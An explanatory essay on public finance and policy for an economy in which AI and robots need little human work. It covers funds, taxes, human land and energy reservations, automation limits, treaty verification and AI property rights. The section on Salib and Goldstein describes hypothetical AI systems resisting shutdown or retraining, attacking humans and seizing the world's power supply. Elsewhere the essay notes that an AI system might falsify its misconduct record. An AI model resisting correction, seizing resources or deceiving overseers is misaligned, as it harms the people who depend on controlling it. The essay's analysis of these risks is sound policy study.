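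Even 4 per cent is less than many governments now spend on pensions. But somebody has to keep paying it every year, and people whose work nobody needs can't strike if the payments stop. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded public investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, even though the fund held more than $50 billion and the recipients were voters in a rich democracy that still needed their work. The state's supreme court later ruled that each year's payment depends on the legislature. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that sharing the gains from AI requires political will, which the article describes as lacking.

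Public ownership would give people a claim on profits that doesn't depend on passing a new tax. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and is worth roughly $350,000 per citizen. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, see such funds as insurance, because their returns would stay modest if AI progress stalled and rise if AI transformed the economy. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, according to the Brookings Institution's page for *Public finance in the age of AI*, which adds that Anthropic had no input.)

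A very large fund could support everyone. If all capital were worth three years' output, a fund that owned a tenth of it and paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would distribute 1.2 per cent of output. That would cover the whole cost of supporting everyone after 20 years of fast growth, provided that land and energy had not become more expensive. But the fund's holdings would halve about every 17 years relative to those of owners who reinvested everything, so it would need new money from taxes to keep its share. A government short of cash could also sell the fund's shares.

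Korinek and Lockwood also discuss giving shares directly to individuals, which they call "Universal Basic Capital". A small version exists in the United States, where a 2025 law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grew by 18 per cent a year, the child would have nearly $20,000 at eighteen, compared with about $2,400 at 5 per cent. People born earlier get no grant, although they would be the first to lose their wages. Another proposal, the windfall clause, is a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits. A company gives up little by making this promise before the profits arrive, and enforcing it would mean suing a company that might by then be the most powerful in the world.

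### What to tax

Wages are now the main source of tax revenue in rich countries. Korinek and Lockwood consider how governments could replace that revenue in two stages. In the first, people do little of the work but still consume most of the output, so a government can tax what they buy. A steady 25 per cent tax on prices takes a fifth of everyone's purchasing power, which is equivalent to taxing wages and existing wealth at 20 per cent. A shareholder pays it when she spends her dividends, and it doesn't discourage her from investing them.

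The same reasoning favours some taxes on AI over others. A tax on bakery robots raises the price of bread and discourages the owner from buying better robots. A tax that households pay when they hire a cleaning robot doesn't discourage investment in the same way. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services at the point of final use, and leave taxes on robots and computing hardware mainly for the second stage. In American public debate, the more popular idea is a tax on computing power that would fund a basic income. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that both sides of this debate rely on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. This objection applies less to funds that hold shares than to a permanent tax designed for one particular future.

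Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest treating radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets the same way. But a land tax based on what a data centre would pay for the land could force people out of their homes, so it would need to exempt a plot large enough to live on.

In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly all the output, so little human spending is left to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this capital to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. If machine capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year, a 4 per cent tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2, so both the capital and people's income from it grow by 15.2 per cent a year. A 10 per cent tax takes 12 in the first year but slows growth to 8 per cent. After about 14 years, the lower tax raises more each year.

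In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's welfare relative to this year's. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent. If people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, as Korinek and Lockwood think likely, the best rate in this example rises to about 11 per cent. The rate therefore depends on people's preferences, but the model makes a larger assumption about politics, which is that a machine owner that controls the entire economy pays whatever tax the government sets.

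Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that governments introduced income and value added taxes in response to major economic shifts, sometimes belatedly. A delay would be riskier here because, at 18 per cent annual growth, a government that waited ten years would be trying to tax an economy five times as large, whose owners would have had ten more years to gain influence. Consumption and land taxes are common today, but no national government appears to have adopted a general tax on computing power, and none taxes AI systems as owners in their own right.

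### Land and energy that machines can't buy

A subsistence income still leaves people bidding against machines for land and energy. Korinek's "human reservation" would take some of these resources out of the bidding by giving people restricted property rights over them. He did not work out the details, but one version would give each person a plot of land and an energy allowance that they could use, or rent out for a few years, but never sell.

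The ban on sales matters because a family that sold its land early in a machine boom might never be able to buy any back. A reservation can fail even without an invasion if a legislature relaxes its rules. Tribes in the United States lost land after an 1887 law divided land they held in common into individual plots, which the owners could eventually sell, and opened much of the rest to settlers.

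Reserving energy for humans would take very little from machine owners. Ten billion people using energy at today's average rate, about 2,400 watts each, would need less than 0.02 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Reserving land would take more from them, because the world's cropland covers about 1.6 billion hectares, roughly an eighth of all ice-free land. The reserved area could shrink if people learned to grow food on less land, and the loss would matter less to machine owners if they could build in space.

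Land registries and courts would have to enforce the reservation of land for humans. The Philippines illustrates the difficulty. Its constitution generally bars foreigners from owning land, and the country has had a law since 1936 against using citizens as fronts for foreign owners. An AI system with money could also hire human fronts, some of whom might badly need the income.

A limit on waste heat would protect people outside the reserved areas. Suppose governments capped the heat from industry at a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This cap is about six times present energy use, and that much heat would warm the planet by roughly 0.07°C before clouds, ice and water vapour responded. If governments divided the permits equally among ten billion people, each person could release about 12,000 watts. Someone who used 2,400 watts could rent the rest of her allowance to machine owners,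 and the rent would rise as they competed for it. Her income would grow with the machine economy and would not depend on a yearly budget vote.

Such a cap would need to be paired with a limit on land use. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, so machine owners could avoid buying permits by covering farmland with panels. Energy use that doubled every year would reach the cap in less than three years, and the gains from breaking it would keep rising after that.

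There is no global limit on waste heat, and nobody has reserved land to keep machines off it. But some governments have restricted data centres because of concerns about electricity supplies. Singapore paused approvals of new ones from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centre connections around Dublin in the early 2020s. So governments can refuse machine owners when voters can see that electricity is running short.

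### Keeping people necessary

Limits on automation would try to preserve people's bargaining power instead of replacing it with a legal claim. Some laws already limit automation, though that wasn't their purpose. Korinek (2024) notes that current law requires lawmakers, judges and company officers to be natural persons, and that rules reserve many medical and legal services for human professionals. He expects many of these professionals to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice while adding little. He also thinks societies may relax the rules to improve efficiency or access to healthcare.

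Machines depend on people only if they can't do some necessary step themselves. A law requiring a human signature before a power station starts up doesn't create this dependence, because the station's machines could still run it if every human vanished. A government that wanted to preserve the dependence would have to stop companies from developing machines that could do the missing step. Stockpiles of spare parts would also matter, because they could keep machines running while the machines learned to do it.

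Reserving some tasks for people might cost the economy little at first. If people kept one task in a hundred and could move freely into it, production could grow about a hundredfold before it ran short of workers, by the same reasoning Binder applies to one task in twenty. But an economy that doubled every year would grow that much in less than seven years. The limit would then start to cost a great deal, just when the machine owners had become much richer. It would also give bargaining power mainly to those who could do the reserved work.

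Steering technical progress is a milder approach. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz on taxing robots that replace workers, so that firms invest instead in tools that make workers more productive. This gives up some output to keep wages higher, which may be worthwhile where redistribution is difficult. Such tools no longer help much once human work has lost most of its value, but governments could still steer research towards cheaper goods for people. Farming that needs less land would be especially useful because it would lower the cost of both a subsistence income and a reservation.

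Monitoring costs less than any of these measures, and it would help governments decide when to use them. Cotra has proposed counting the people AI systems need. This count could show which jobs in mines, power stations and chip factories machines can already do, and how long each site would keep running without its staff. No government is known to publish such a count. Statistical agencies could collect some of the data from employers, but they would also need to know what the machines could do if the workers left.

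Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain why inspectors may struggle to evaluate AI models. The largest models are too expensive for governments or universities to reproduce, so outsiders need access to training methods and data that companies keep secret. Regulators can test a finished car, by contrast, without knowing everything about the factory. Even with access, inspectors might not get honest answers. Hadfield and Koh note that banks tend to game their stress tests, and AI companies might do the same.

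### Would rivals keep to the limits?

A country that restricted automation would risk falling behind countries that didn't. Suppose unrestricted machine industry doubles every year and restricted industry every two years. If two countries start equal, the unrestricted one has 32 times as much industry after a decade. That could be enough to threaten the other militarily, so each government has a reason to restrict automation only if it believes its rivals are doing the same. Companies face a similar problem within one country, but a government can impose a rule on all of them.

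Physical industry is hard to hide. Mines and power stations show up in satellite images, and large factories release heat. A secret machine economy would also need time to matter. If it started at 1 per cent of the size of a rival's industry and doubled every year while the rival's industry doubled every two years, it would take about 13 years to catch up. So an agreement could survive some cheating if inspectors found the hidden factories within a few years.

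Verifying what machines can do is much harder than counting them. A company might keep a thousand people on the payroll to satisfy inspectors while its robots learned to do all their jobs. Inspectors would have to send the staff home, see whether the plant kept running, and introduce faults to see whether the machines could repair them. Even a month-long test would miss failures that take years to develop. Governments would also have to share details of software and chip-making that they now protect from one another.

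Nuclear treaties suggest that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, though not for ever. Under the New START treaty of 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear weapons sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Limits on robots would be harder to sustain in one respect, because an extra robot, unlike an extra warhead, can earn back its cost.

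### Should AI systems own property?

The policies described so far all protect people from machines that might want their resources. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what would give the machines a reason to leave people in peace. They consider AI systems that can make long-term plans and have different goals from humans. Under current law, such systems are the property of companies, which would have a strong incentive to shut them down or retrain them. An AI system that foresaw this would have an incentive to resist.

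Salib and Goldstein describe the conflict between humans and AI as a game in which each side can attack or leave the other alone. If both refrain, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get less than if neither had. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

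A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only for some payoffs. In the model, the law leads people to force the AI to work for them instead of trying to destroy it. People then get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and people prefer this arrangement because they would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to divide, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to accept the arrangement. The AI would also know that people might later repeal the law.

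Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then trade a cure for a disease for computing time, leaving both sides better off. The prospect of many more such deals would make peace worth more than conquest. In their model, trade raises the total value of peace to the two sides from 6,000 to 10,000. Peace still isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack would do better to attack first. Legal rights would help each side see that the other planned to trade.

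Studies of human trade suggest that trade could help keep peace between humans and machines. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they concern people who were roughly equal in ability and could not copy themselves, so they are weaker evidence about machines that might soon be able to do without humans.

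Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer, but they hope comparative advantage will prevent this. An AI short of chips might hire a person to maintain its servers, because she doesn't need chips to live and the AI can put its own to better use. If the AI is short of energy, however, feeding her takes energy that a robot would use more efficiently, and the AI's best choice may be to take the world's power supply for itself. The same shortage threatens wages. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, but on Earth a limit on waste heat would eventually make energy scarce again.

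Giving AI systems property rights could also speed up the transfer of resources from humans to machines. AI systems that could legally own and reinvest wealth could begin to overtake human owners who have to spend part of theirs. They could also pay for more copies of themselves, each with its own rights, and the larger population might press for votes. Supporters of these rights can reply that people would still get richer in absolute terms, at least in manufactured goods.

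Salib and Goldstein suggest making AI systems' rights conditional on their not using their wealth to become more dangerous to people. Someone would have to notice a breach and be strong enough to punish it, so the condition would work best early on, when people needed it least. A government could combine their proposal with a human reservation by letting AI systems own machines and trade services but not buy land. AI systems would still have much of their reason to trade, and people would have somewhere to live if the trade ended.

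### AI systems in current law

Several American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. A 2025 bill in Ohio went further and proposed to stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the European Union did not create that status.

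These laws obstruct Salib and Goldstein's scheme, but they do little to keep wealth under human control, because AI systems can still run companies while human directors sign the documents. A law meant to keep humans in control of wealth would have to depend on who can actually overrule the software, which is much harder for a court to establish than whose name is on the register.

Hadfield and Koh examine what it would take to hold AI systems to any rules. Governments register people and companies so that courts and tax offices can find them. The Qin state in China, for example, imposed surnames in the fourth century BC partly to collect taxes. A tax on machine wealth would need a similar register of AI systems. One option is to link each system to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could neither foresee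 nor prevent, and owners increasingly give AI systems broad goals and let the systems work out the details.

The other option Hadfield and Koh discuss is to make the AI system a legal person that others can sue. It would then need assets for a court to seize, so a government might give AI systems property only to make them accountable. Hadfield and Koh also discuss licensing AI systems in fields such as finance and infrastructure, and keeping lasting records of their misconduct. But an AI system might falsify its record, and a permanent blacklist could exclude a system for an honest mistake. As of late 2026, most of these ideas are still topics for research, and no country has a general register of AI systems that it could use to tax what they control.

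### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports its three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

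As reported, these proposals and promises concern how companies develop and control AI models. None of them limits robots, automated mines or chip factories, or addresses how many people the production stack still needs. They could still delay self-sufficiency if Cotra is right that robots are held back more by the AI that controls them than by their hardware. If Lee is right that hardware is the bottleneck, a pause in training models would make little difference, and factories could go on building robots in the meantime. When training resumed, a more capable model would have more machines to run.

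The new evaluators could close part of this gap by testing whether a company's models can diagnose a broken lithography machine or direct robots through the repair of a power station. They would not see the robot factories, which mostly belong to other companies, many of them in China. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. They could use those talks to exchange figures on robot production and on how many people still work in each country's mines, power stations and chip factories, though neither government has announced such an exchange.
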